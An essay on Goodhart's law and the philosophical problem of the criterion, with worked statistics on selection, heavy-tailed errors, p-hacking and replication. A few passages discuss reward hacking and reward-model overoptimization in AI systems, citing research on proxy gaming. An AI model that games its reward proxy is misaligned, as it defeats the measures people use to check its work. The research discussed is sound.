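# Goodhart's law and the problem of the criterion: whether any test of truth holds up under pressure

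## What the problem of the criterion is, and what Goodhart's law adds

A criterion is a rule or mark by which people accept a claim as true or reject it as false. Mathematicians use proof, courts rely on the credentials of expert witnesses, and much of science uses tests of statistical significance. Philosophers have known since antiquity that it is hard to justify a criterion without already knowing which claims are true, and they call this difficulty the problem of the criterion. According to Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed half in jest in 1975, a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. If this also holds for criteria, a criterion may stop separating true claims from false ones once people have reasons to make their claims meet it.

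Both problems arise in ordinary cases. Suppose a woman with migraines reads that magnesium tablets prevent them. She cannot run a clinical trial, so she checks whether the finding appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, one whose editors ask other researchers to vet papers before publication. It did, so she accepts the claim.

Her criterion is a proxy criterion because it checks something correlated with truth instead of truth itself. Being in print does not make magnesium work, and the reviewers read a manuscript without meeting the patients. The natural reason to trust the journal is that journals have a good record. But to know that the record is good, she must know that a fair number of published claims are true, and if she learned those truths from journals, she has relied on the criterion she is trying to justify.

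Now suppose that the record really was good for a long time. Universities also use publication, but to identify good researchers. The EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. Some of them may start sending seriously flawed work to low-integrity publications, or cutting one paper into three. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper by the philosopher Sven Neth forthcoming in 2026, describes a department that maximizes its publication count. Research improves at first, and then the staff flood the journals with variations on the same paper. Promoting researchers this way can make publication a less reliable test for the patient who wants to know about magnesium, because authors now have a reason to publish claims whether or not they are true.

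Proxies are imperfect in different ways. Neth uses the term "subset proxy" for a proxy that responds to only some of the relevant features. A reviewer's checklist that covers sample size but not how the doctors recruited their patients would be one. A correlated proxy measures something else that correlates with the thing of interest. Publication, as the patient uses it, is closer to a correlated proxy.

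### Two questions, each waiting on the other

The problem of the criterion has many versions, about knowledge, about justified belief, even about right action. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* they all come down to a pair of questions:

1. Which propositions are true?
2. How can we tell which propositions are true?

If the patient starts with question 1, she needs some way of telling true claims about migraine from false ones, or her list of true claims will be guesswork. But that requires an answer to question 2. If she starts with question 2 instead, she finds several candidates, such as peer review, a friend's experience and the manufacturer's leaflet. To choose among them, she has to see which one mostly produces true claims, and for that she needs some true claims to check them against, which brings her back to question 1.

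The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm illustrates this in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), a reprint of a 1973 lecture, with a pile of apples, an image he takes from Descartes. Anyone can sort good apples from bad, because people already know how a bad apple looks, feels and tastes. We start with no such method for sorting beliefs. We could look for a good method of choosing methods, but then we would need a way of choosing that, and so on without end. We also can't defend a method by pointing at the beliefs it discarded and saying that they are plainly bad. Chisholm's sceptic replies that if we can already see which beliefs are bad, we didn't need a method.

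The problem of the criterion is about how to tell what is true, not what truth is. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, one can answer the two questions without any theory of truth, and have a well-developed theory of truth without an answer to either. A commuter who has never wondered what truth consists in can still sort true train times from false ones by looking at the departure board. A philosopher may ably defend the view that a statement is true when it corresponds to the facts, yet have no idea whether magnesium prevents migraine.

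### From Sextus to Chisholm

The oldest surviving statement of the problem is in the second book of the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic who probably lived around AD 200. He wrote against schools that claimed to have a criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the Epicureans appealed to primitive truths that come from the senses, preconceptions and feelings and must be accepted without proof. The Stoics appealed to a special kind of impression, so clear that it guaranteed its own truth. Both schools meant to rely on their criterion to work out everything less obvious. Sextus also gave the whole first book of *Against the Logicians* to the subject, as Anna Tigani notes in *Criterion of truth and common beliefs*.

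Sextus argued partly from the observation that a person defending a claim has only three options. She can give reasons for her reasons for ever, return to the claim she started from, or stop at something she leaves unsupported. Anyone defending a criterion also has to do one of these. Sextus set the arguments on each side against one another and suspended judgement. He did not infer that there is no criterion, which he would have counted as a dogma too.

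Philosophers call this circle the diallelus, or "the wheel". Montaigne used that word in the late 1500s when he argued that we need an instrument to judge appearances, a demonstration to verify the instrument, and an instrument to verify the demonstration. Hegel took up the problem in 1807. Some decades later, so did two Catholic philosophers, Cardinal Mercier and his student Coffey, and Chisholm found it in their books. Chisholm's 1973 lecture is the main reason anyone in the field discusses the problem today, though Robert Amico has argued that Chisholm was wrong to think he had revived the same one.

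Chisholm saw three possible responses. Methodism starts from a criterion and uses it to decide which claims are true. Particularism starts from particular claims taken as known, such as "this is a hand", and derives a criterion from them. Scepticism is the view that we can't answer either question without first answering the other, so we can't answer either. Chisholm preferred particularism but admitted that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." Later philosophers have added other responses, including coherentism, which starts from claims and criteria together and adjusts each to fit the other.

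### From a monetary target to a general law

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so many of them began to target a quantity of money instead. There are several ways of counting the money in an economy, and each country chose the one that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the very quantities the banks had picked as targets. His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) recounts this history and quotes a remark attributed to the governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary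 targets; rather they left us."

Goodhart named the law in a paper on British monetary management at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

This is thin evidence. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A bank that picks the quantity with the best record should also expect some disappointment even if it then does nothing, since part of a best record is usually luck.

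The law does have plausible mechanisms, however. Michael McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, quotes the explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial assets, so a bank that faces a limit on one kind of money can do its business in another. Goodhart adds a mechanism involving the officials who set the target. They want to show that they met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it. In journals, the worry applies to editors as well as authors, because an editor has little to gain from finding out that last year's issues were full of mistakes.

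The best-known version came two decades later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everybody expects them to get one.

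Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but it leaves out part of Goodhart's claim. A statistical regularity is a relation between two things, in Goodhart's case a quantity of money and the inflation that the banks cared about. "Measure" refers to only one of them. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, shows why this matters with two counterexamples. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and targeting the temperature doesn't make it a bad measure of what the thermostat is there to control. A government that wants to eliminate smallpox can target the number of infections, and that number remains a very good guide to whether it is succeeding. In both cases the target is the thing of interest. Davies reads Goodhart's law as a statement about proxies for the hidden internal states of complex systems. He advises targeting what you care about, although he grants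 that people can undermine a system in plenty of other ways.

I think that Davies is right about the wording, but his examples are a little cleaner than life.

The government counts reported infections, and a district officer who fears for his job can leave some out. A thermostat responds to its sensor, so a candle under the sensor will leave the room cold. People care about the infections and the temperature, but they learn about them through reports and readings, which are also proxies. A household thermostat is protected mainly because nobody in the house gains from a false reading.

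Later wordings often restore the missing half. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* describes a proxy for some value that ceases to be a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimization pressure. The stock example is a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and turned to making tiny ones. This wording still makes the failure sound more inevitable than it is. Neth works through a small model in which true value is the sum of happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximizes *x* alone and ends up at about *x* = 4.25, *y* = 0, with a true value of about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if she started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if she started at (2, 2). Whether the pressure did harm depends on where she began, which supports Goodhart's own choice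 of "tend to". Proxies can also fail in different ways, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sort into types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018).

### Justifying a criterion and keeping it reliable

The problem of the criterion is how anyone could justify a criterion in the first place. It arises even if nobody lies and the world doesn't change. If every paper in the patient's journal were true and always would be, she would still have to say how she knows that.

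Goodhart's law concerns whether a criterion stays reliable in use. It assumes that somebody has already observed a regularity, for instance that published claims are mostly true, whereas the sceptic says we cannot get that far. Selection pressure, meaning any process that favours claims because they pass the criterion, threatens the regularity even when nobody intends to deceive. If journals prefer striking results and universities promote the people who publish, then researchers whose habits happen to produce striking results will do well, including those who sincerely believe their claims.

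A criterion can therefore be perfectly reliable even if nobody can justify it, and a criterion with an excellent justification from its past record can later become unreliable.

### Where the two problems meet

Goodhart's law and the problem of the criterion both apply when someone asks whether a criterion has become less reliable. In an invented example, researchers submit 200 claims a year to a journal, 100 true and 100 false. The reviewers accept 80 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, so the false acceptance rate (the share of false claims that pass) is 10%. The journal prints 90 claims, and 89% of them are true. Some years later, authors have learned what reviewers look for, and 40 of the 100 false claims get through. The reviewers still accept 80 true claims, so the journal prints 120 claims, and 67% of them are true.

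The patient would notice that the journal prints more papers, each with the same mark as before. She couldn't tell from the increase alone that anything was wrong. If the reviewers had kept to their old standards while the researchers got better at their work, submitting 143 true claims and 57 false ones, the journal would also have printed about 120 claims, 95% of them true. To tell these two journals apart, she needs some other way of finding out which claims are true.

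Sextus gives an example that fits her position. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that someone who has never met Socrates and looks at a picture of him does not know whether it is like him. Sextus was attacking the idea that the mind can check the senses against the objects perceived, but his point also applies to a criterion that has drifted. If the picture slowly changed, someone who had only the picture could not tell whether it was becoming more or less like Socrates.

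The central banks had separate statistics on incomes and prices, so they could see when the money figures stopped tracking them. Many claims have no such independent check, or have one that rests on a further criterion, such as the verdict of a team that repeats the trial. Then one has to ask how reliable that criterion is, and whether anybody has an interest in passing it. On this view, Goodhart's law makes the ancient problem recur, because the justification that was good enough when people adopted the criterion no longer holds, and they need fresh access to the truth to renew it.

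Nobody has established this argument as a general result, and it still needs testing. Chisholm gave his lecture two years before Goodhart's remark, and Goodhart was talking about money. The argument might fail in at least three places. First, the other access to the truth may not need to be large, since a careful check of a few dozen papers could reveal a fall from 89% to 67% without settling the rest. Second, we can spot some signs of drift without knowing which claims are true. If a journal prints both that magnesium prevents migraine and that it does not, we can tell by logic alone that at least one of the papers is wrong. Third, some criteria may be so closely tied to truth that no amount of pressure can separate them from it, and formal proof is the obvious candidate. A sceptic can correctly reply that the check, the logic and the proof also need justifying, but that is the original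 problem of the criterion, which would exist even if no criterion had ever drifted.

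## How repeated search for claims that pass weakens a test

Suppose that magnesium tablets don't prevent migraine, and that twenty research teams, unaware of one another, test whether they do. Each team uses a statistical test that passes a useless treatment 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the twenty gets a pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If journals publish the passes and the other teams don't submit their results, the patient from the last section will probably find a paper in favour of magnesium and none against it.

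A reader who accepts a claim because somebody has published a passing result is using a weaker test than the laboratories did. If twenty teams independently test a false claim, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance that at least one team gets a pass is 64%. This is true even if every laboratory's test works as advertised and nobody deceives the reader. She can't correct for it, because she sees one paper and doesn't know how many failed attempts went unpublished.

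Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can diverge from its goal, and real cases often mix them. In the regressional variant, whoever picks the best scores also picks the errors that happened to raise them, as the journals did with magnesium. In the extremal variant, selection reaches cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the relation. The adversarial variant involves another party with different aims, and it includes the deliberate imitation of true claims, which the next section discusses.

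### How much of a high score is luck

Let a claim's score *X* be its merit *V* plus an error *E*. For magnesium, *V* could be how much the tablets really help and *X* how much they seemed to help in a trial. Suppose that merit and error are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. Then

expected merit at score *x* = *x* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)),

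where var is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from merit. If merit and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and a claim that scores 4 has an expected merit of 2. Errors average zero over all claims, but among claims that score 4 they average 2, since a lucky error is one of the ways to get a 4.

The formula comes from the best straight-line prediction of *V* from *X*. The slope of that line is the covariance of *V* and *X* divided by the variance of *X*. The error is independent of merit, so the covariance is var(*V*) and the variance of *X* is var(*V*) + var(*E*). For normal variables, the line gives the expected value of *V* given *X* exactly.

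The table shows what happens when someone searches a pool of claims and keeps the one with the best score, with both variances set to 1.

| Claims tried | Expected score of the winner | Expected merit of the winner | Expected merit of the truly best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A longer search finds a better claim, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by more, by 1.1 after ten tries and 2.3 after a thousand. If regressional Goodhart is the only problem, the searcher should still choose the claim with the highest score, but not take that score at face value.

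Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about reasoning agents that are part of the world they reason about, still treats it as the easiest of the four to beat. Its advice is to "just use Bayes!", which means multiplying each score by the fraction in the formula. This can change which claim ranks first if some studies are noisier than others. For example, if merit has variance 1, a small study with error variance 3 that scores 4 has an expected merit of 1, while a large study with error variance 1/3 that scores 3 has an expected merit of 2.25.

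The fraction can't be calculated from the scores alone. If the scores have a variance of 2, merit could account for 1.9 of it and error for 0.1, or the reverse. The estimated merit of a claim that scored 4 would be 3.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A statistician can estimate the error by measuring the same claims again, provided the second measurement doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. Correcting a criterion for luck therefore requires some information about merit that didn't come from the criterion, which is the problem of the criterion on a small scale.

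The formula also assumes that merit and error are unrelated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption for normally distributed variables. Let *a* be the variance of merit, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them, with *a* larger than *b*. As the threshold *m* for acceptance rises, the expected merit of the claims above it approaches *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the expected merit approaches 0.67*m* when merit and error are unrelated, about 0.63*m* when the covariance is 0.5, and 0.75*m* when it is −0.5. Merit keeps rising in all three cases, but the correlation between score and merit within the accepted group fades, so scores become less and less useful for identifying the best accepted claim. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign".

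### Errors with heavy tails

Everything so far depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors are extremely rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, notes that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Under a bell curve, then, a claim with a huge score probably has both fairly large merit and a fairly large error, since a gigantic error alone would be much less likely.

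Some errors can make a stricter selection worse. Suppose that a review ranks 10,000 claims by their measured effect. The claims' merit is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measurements are perfect except for ten random claims, where somebody typed a figure in the wrong units and added 100 to the measured effect. If the reviewers keep the top 1,000 claims, the average merit is about 1.7. If they keep the top 100, it is about 2.4. If they keep the top ten, they keep only the claims with typing errors, whose expected merit is 0.

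A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values become rare only slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the effects of different tails when the error is independent of the goal. One calculation explains most of the differences. It compares how far we expect two claims to overshoot a bar of 100, given that both clear it, when one has merit 1 and the other has merit 0. The better claim needs an error of at least 99 to clear the bar, and the worse one needs at least 100.

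- With normal errors, the larger the error already is, the smaller the expected overshoot. The better claim overshoots more, so a higher score remains a sign of higher merit, though an increasingly faint one.
- With exponential errors, the expected overshoot is the same at every size. When merit is bounded, as it is in their example, the correlation between score and merit among the top claims is exactly zero beyond some threshold, and further selection is useless.
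- With power-law errors, the expected overshoot is proportional to the size already reached, so the worse claim overshoots more. Among the top claims, a higher score is now a sign of *lower* merit.

In the power-law case with bounded merit, raising the threshold first increases the expected merit of the accepted claims, then lowers it until it returns to the average for the whole pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough rule, that accepting a smaller fraction than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and merit in the whole pool. Under this rule, the smallest safe fraction is about 14% when the correlation is 0.99, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for thin-tailed errors, and even with heavy-tailed errors, the point at which harm begins varies. In one of their examples, where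 merit itself follows a power law, harm begins only when about one candidate in four million is selected.

"Harm" here means that strict selection does worse than lenient selection. Strict selection can't do worse than no selection as long as merit and error are independent, because for any given error a better claim is more likely to pass. One reader of the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to its title because the worst result its theorem allows is no better than no selection. The reply was that this is bad enough when someone was counting on the selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the paper that grew out of the post, applies the result to AI systems trained on human feedback.

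If the errors are not independent of merit, selecting claims by a test can give worse results than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of merit, but the expected merit of the accepted claims falls without limit as the passing threshold rises. This happens because the errors have the heaviest tails for the worst claims. Such a pattern is plausible in research, where a careless team may both have poorer ideas and make larger errors.

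Lighter tails are not always safer. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with small merit, and merit falls to its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a simpler case, in which merit is normal with variance 1 and error is normal with variance 4. If the two are independent, stricter selection keeps raising expected merit. But if the error is removed for every claim whose merit lies outside the range from −1 to 1, excellent claims can no longer benefit from lucky errors, and nearly all very high scores go to mediocre ones. The comment gives the expected merit in the limit as 0. The correct value is 1, because the claims nearest the top of the mediocre range need the least luck, but measuring the best claims more accurately still limits the expected merit that selection can reach.

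Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these theorems to argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error, and the error can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves out. They conclude that the harmful regime is a plausible default, while granting that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. The claim that nobody can measure the tail also applies to tests of truth in general. The conclusion about the default is weaker, because not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no evidence that it is heavy, and the counterexamples above show that the tail alone doesn't determine whether optimization is harmful. For published research, replication can provide some evidence. If the studies with the most striking results fail to replicate more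 often than those with moderately striking results, then large errors dominate at the top.

### Leaving the familiar range, and acting on the proxy

The typing errors were rare accidents in a pool that otherwise behaved normally. In the extremal variant, the relation between proxy and goal is different at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may have fitted too simple a model to their data, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight over a short stretch. Or the situation itself may change at some point, as when the wind becomes too strong for an instrument to withstand and its readings are too low from then on.

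A trial in which magnesium spares patients two migraines a month is better evidence that magnesium works than one in which it spares them half a migraine. A trial in which every patient is cured in a week is worse evidence than either, because a mistake in the data is then the more likely explanation. The rule that bigger effects are more credible worked reasonably well over the range in which people learned it, but someone who searches for the biggest effects will leave that range. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. The correction from the regression formula doesn't help much, since it would only reduce a preposterous score of 40 to 20.

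The causal variant of Goodhart's law requires someone to intervene. Suppose papers with many robustness checks (repeat analyses under slightly different assumptions) have turned out to be more reliable because careful researchers tend to run such checks. If an editor then demands ten checks from everyone, careless researchers will run ten as well, and the number of checks will no longer distinguish them from careful ones. This happens even though the original correlation was real and nobody cheated, because the rule, rather than the researchers' care, now determines how many checks they run.

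Manheim and Garrabrant list three places where an intervention can weaken the link between a proxy and a goal: at a cause they share, at a step between goal and proxy, or at the proxy itself. A teacher who trains her pupils in general test-taking acts on a cause shared by two different tests, and scores on one then predict scores on the other less well. A teacher who raises the marks acts on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant insist that when people only select and don't intervene, a mistake about causes only makes the regressional or extremal problem worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term "causal Goodhart" more loosely. In their example, a scoring model learns to give long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for high scores produces longer answers that are no better. They too expect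 this to look much like the regressional variant in practice.

The remedy depends on whether the papers have already been written. Someone who only chooses among finished papers can discount the scores, but someone who sets rules for future papers has to ask what made the old proxy work and whether that will still be present once everyone follows the rule.

### When the pursuit of a proxy does damage

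The models with errors describe choosing from a pool. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell instead model someone who changes the world to raise a proxy. Neth restates and criticizes their model. A state of the world is a list of *n* features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function limits which states are attainable. All three functions are continuous and increase whenever a feature they depend on increases.

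Their basic theorem is that if the optimizer approaches a state where the proxy is as high as the available resources allow, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would free resources for a feature that the proxy counts, so the proxy could have been higher. Similarly, if a journal's reviewers count sample size but ignore how the doctors recruited their patients, a team with a fixed budget that pursues acceptance as far as it can will spend only the unavoidable minimum on recruitment.

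The argument depends heavily on its assumption about the resources that improvements require. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* complains that the assumption rules out cases where improving one feature also improves another without extra effort, which are common in real life. For example, a larger trial may force a team to recruit more carefully because it has to involve several hospitals. The assumption is more reasonable once all such gains have run out.

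The theorem also doesn't imply that anyone is worse off, because if the omitted features matter little, the gains may outweigh the loss from driving them to their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called Compactness: for every level of utility, the set of states that reach at least this level and are feasible given the available resources is closed and bounded, ignoring the lowest possible values of the features. Roughly, nobody can keep sacrificing one feature for another forever without either running out of resources or seeing utility fall. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for any proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is some omitted feature such that, if its minimum is low enough, maximizing the proxy will eventually push true utility down to that level and keep it there.

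Neth has two objections. One is that the theorem guarantees terrible utility only when the omitted feature can fall low enough, and often it can't. In his example, an optimizer who starts with modest amounts of happiness and beauty ends up slightly better off because beauty can't fall below zero. A legal minimum for patient recruitment would protect research in the same way. So Compactness is too weak to show that any damage occurs.

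His other objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If utility never falls below some floor, every feasible state meets that floor, and the set of feasible states is unbounded if we ignore the minimum values. But a proxy can still fail when badness has a limit. Neth rescales the utility in his example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The optimizer makes the same mistake as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

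He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with the basic theorem, this implies that maximizing the proxy never gives the best possible result.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. This implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were when they started.

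In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds at every starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the optimizer started when she lost utility, and fails at (2, 2), where she started when she gained it.

A critic could fairly say that Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is meant to prove. The theorem puts the omitted feature at its minimum, and the condition is that this is worse than the status quo, so the conclusion follows in one step. But a reformer can still use the condition before she turns a proxy into a target, by checking whether the proxy omits something that we now have and would be worse off without, whatever else we gained. Publication as a criterion clearly does omit something like this, since a journal full of impressive papers about effects that don't exist is worse than an ordinary journal.

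Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run, and that they don't show how fast things go wrong without further assumptions about the path the optimizer takes. The model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour. Neth considers remedies such as switching to a new proxy or stopping when things get worse, but knowing when to do either requires being able to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, which is the same difficulty the patient had with her journal.

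In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues study when a proxy is impossible to game. Their agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. A proxy is hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the expected score on the proxy while lowering it on the true goal. They prove that when the agent may choose any policy, including any that randomizes among actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal scores all policies equally.

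The result holds because an expected score in their setting is a linear function of how often the agent visits each situation, so the proxy and the goal each have a fixed direction of increase. If those directions differ at all, some change of policy raises one score and lowers the other. With a finite list of policies, that change may not be available, and they show that useful but imperfect unhackable proxies then exist. Both halves of the result concern what is possible, and a harmful change can exist without anyone finding it or preferring it to a harmless one. Still, the result suggests that one can sometimes protect an imperfect criterion by restricting what people may do to satisfy it.

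### Statistical significance

People have probably studied statistical significance under this kind of pressure more closely than any other criterion. A result is significant at the 5% threshold if results at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. The power of a test is the share of true hypotheses it detects.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power, and 10% of the hypotheses are true. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 come out significant. Of the 900 false ones, 45 (5%) do. So 80 of the 125 significant results, or 64%, are true. Many people expect 95%, because they mistake the 5% of false claims that pass for the share of passing claims that are false.

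The calculation assumes that each team chooses one analysis before it sees the data. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated researchers who decide as they go along, using data with no real effect. These researchers could choose between two correlated outcome measures, add ten more participants per group if the first twenty gave no significant result, adjust for the participants' sex, and leave out one of three experimental conditions. Each freedom alone raised the false positive rate from 5% to between about 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%.

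To show how ordinary such choices look in print, they also ran a real experiment and reported only the choices that worked. Reported this way, the experiment appeared to show that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes students almost a year and a half younger.

Now put 60.7% into the calculation in place of 5%, and leave power at 80%.

| | True hypotheses that pass (of 100) | False hypotheses that pass (of 900) | Share of passing hypotheses that are true |
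|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis, fixed in advance | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| All four freedoms | 80 | 546 | 13% |

A flexible test raises the share of true hypotheses only from 10% among all those tested to 13% among those that pass, so a pass is almost no evidence that a hypothesis is true. The same flexibility also helps true hypotheses pass, which would raise power above the 80% assumed here, but even if every true hypothesis passed, the share would rise only to about 15%.

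The 60.7% comes from a simulation of what researchers could do, not a measurement of what they typically did. With only the first two freedoms, the false positive rate was 14.4%, which would leave about 38% of significant results true. The assumption that 10% of hypotheses are true matters even more. If half are true, 94% of significant results are true under a fixed analysis and 57% under the most flexible one.

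Researchers don't need to intend any of this. An analyst who drops a condition because participants seemed confused may believe she is cleaning up the data, even though she might have kept the condition if the result had been significant with it. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that even if she ran only one analysis, the 5% false-positive rate no longer applies if different data would have led her to a different analysis.

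### What replications found

Repeating studies is one way to find out how many significant results are true. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original results, 97% were significant, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect in the replications was about half the original size.

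The 36% is the share of replications that succeeded, not the share of original claims that were true. The team planned for about 92% power, assuming the original effects were the right size. On that assumption, about 61% of the replications should have succeeded if 64% of the significant originals were true, and about 16% if only 13% were true. The actual 36% lies between the two. It also makes the originals look worse than they were, because selection for significance inflates effects, and a replication planned around an inflated effect has too few participants to detect the real one. The regression formula predicts that effects will shrink on replication even if every researcher was honest and careful, because the journals selected significant results and the replications had new random errors.

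Later projects suggest that the problem extends beyond psychology. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, in which dozens of laboratories repeated biomedical experiments, reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of 47 experiments replicated. SCORE, a large American project on the social and behavioural sciences, reported in 2026 that about half of 164 papers replicated. The projects covered different fields and selected their samples differently, so SCORE's higher figure isn't proof that research has improved.

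The Brazilian range comes from five different definitions of a successful replication, not from uncertainty about what happened in the laboratories. Under one, for example, the new result must be significant; under another, the original estimate must fall within the new estimate's margin of error. The researchers repeated the experiments to check a criterion, and they then had to choose a criterion for the check. The exercise was still useful, because even the most generous definition left more than half of the experiments unconfirmed. But "the replication rate" depends on the definition chosen, so it is not a plain observation against which everyone can measure significance testing.

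### What preregistration repairs

Researchers who preregister a study file their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they see the data. They give up the freedom to change the plan afterward, which addresses the problem of trying several analyses until one passes. A registered report also addresses the problem of studies going unpublished because of their results, since the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the result whatever it turns out to be.

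In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports.

The 96% can't be an unbiased success rate unless power is extraordinarily high. With 80% power, even researchers who tested only true hypotheses would succeed just 80% of the time. The 44% is about what we'd expect with 80% power, a 5% threshold and roughly half of the hypotheses true, which is a much higher share than the 10% in the worked example. Because researchers chose the format themselves, some of the gap between 96% and 44% may reflect different hypotheses. They may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, or for replications of results that others have questioned.

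Preregistration restores the false acceptance rate to the level set by the threshold when researchers follow a precise plan. It limits what they may do to satisfy the criterion, much as a finite list of policies can make an imperfect proxy safe in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. Researchers keep some of their freedom if the plan is vague or if they abandon it without saying so. Readers can discover that a plan was abandoned only by comparing the paper with the registration.

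Even with perfect preregistration, 36% of significant results are false if only 10% of hypotheses are true, as in the first row of the table. Preregistration also doesn't help if a study measures the wrong thing. For example, researchers who count only the migraines patients remember to write down can follow their plan exactly and find that magnesium reduces the number written down when it doesn't reduce the number patients have. Readers and newspapers will also still pick the most striking registered reports, whose reported effects will be too large on average.

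A second test helps more with the false results that remain. If another team repeats all 125 significant studies with the same power and threshold, 64 true claims and about 2 false ones pass again, so 97% of the survivors are true. This holds only if the two teams' errors are independent. If both relied on the same faulty migraine diary, a false claim that passed the first test would tend to pass the second.

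## How false claims acquire the marks of true ones

A company can add footnotes, a graph and a photograph of a doctor to its leaflet so that it looks like the work of people who found that magnesium tablets prevent migraine, even though the company can't make the tablets work. If careful writers usually supply footnotes and careless ones don't, readers can reasonably take footnotes as a sign of truth, which makes footnotes worth faking. Researchers who try one analysis after another until something is significant also raise the share of false claims that pass, but they need data, while an imitator only needs to know what readers look for.

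### What imitation does to the evidence

Suppose that half of 1,000 health claims are true, and that 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones carry a certain mark. A reader who sees the mark should raise her confidence from 50% to 90%, because 450 of the 500 marked claims are true. The table shows what happens when imitators put the mark on 60% of the false claims, and then when false claims multiply until only 20% of all claims are true.

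| | True claims with the mark | False claims with the mark | Chance that a marked claim is true |
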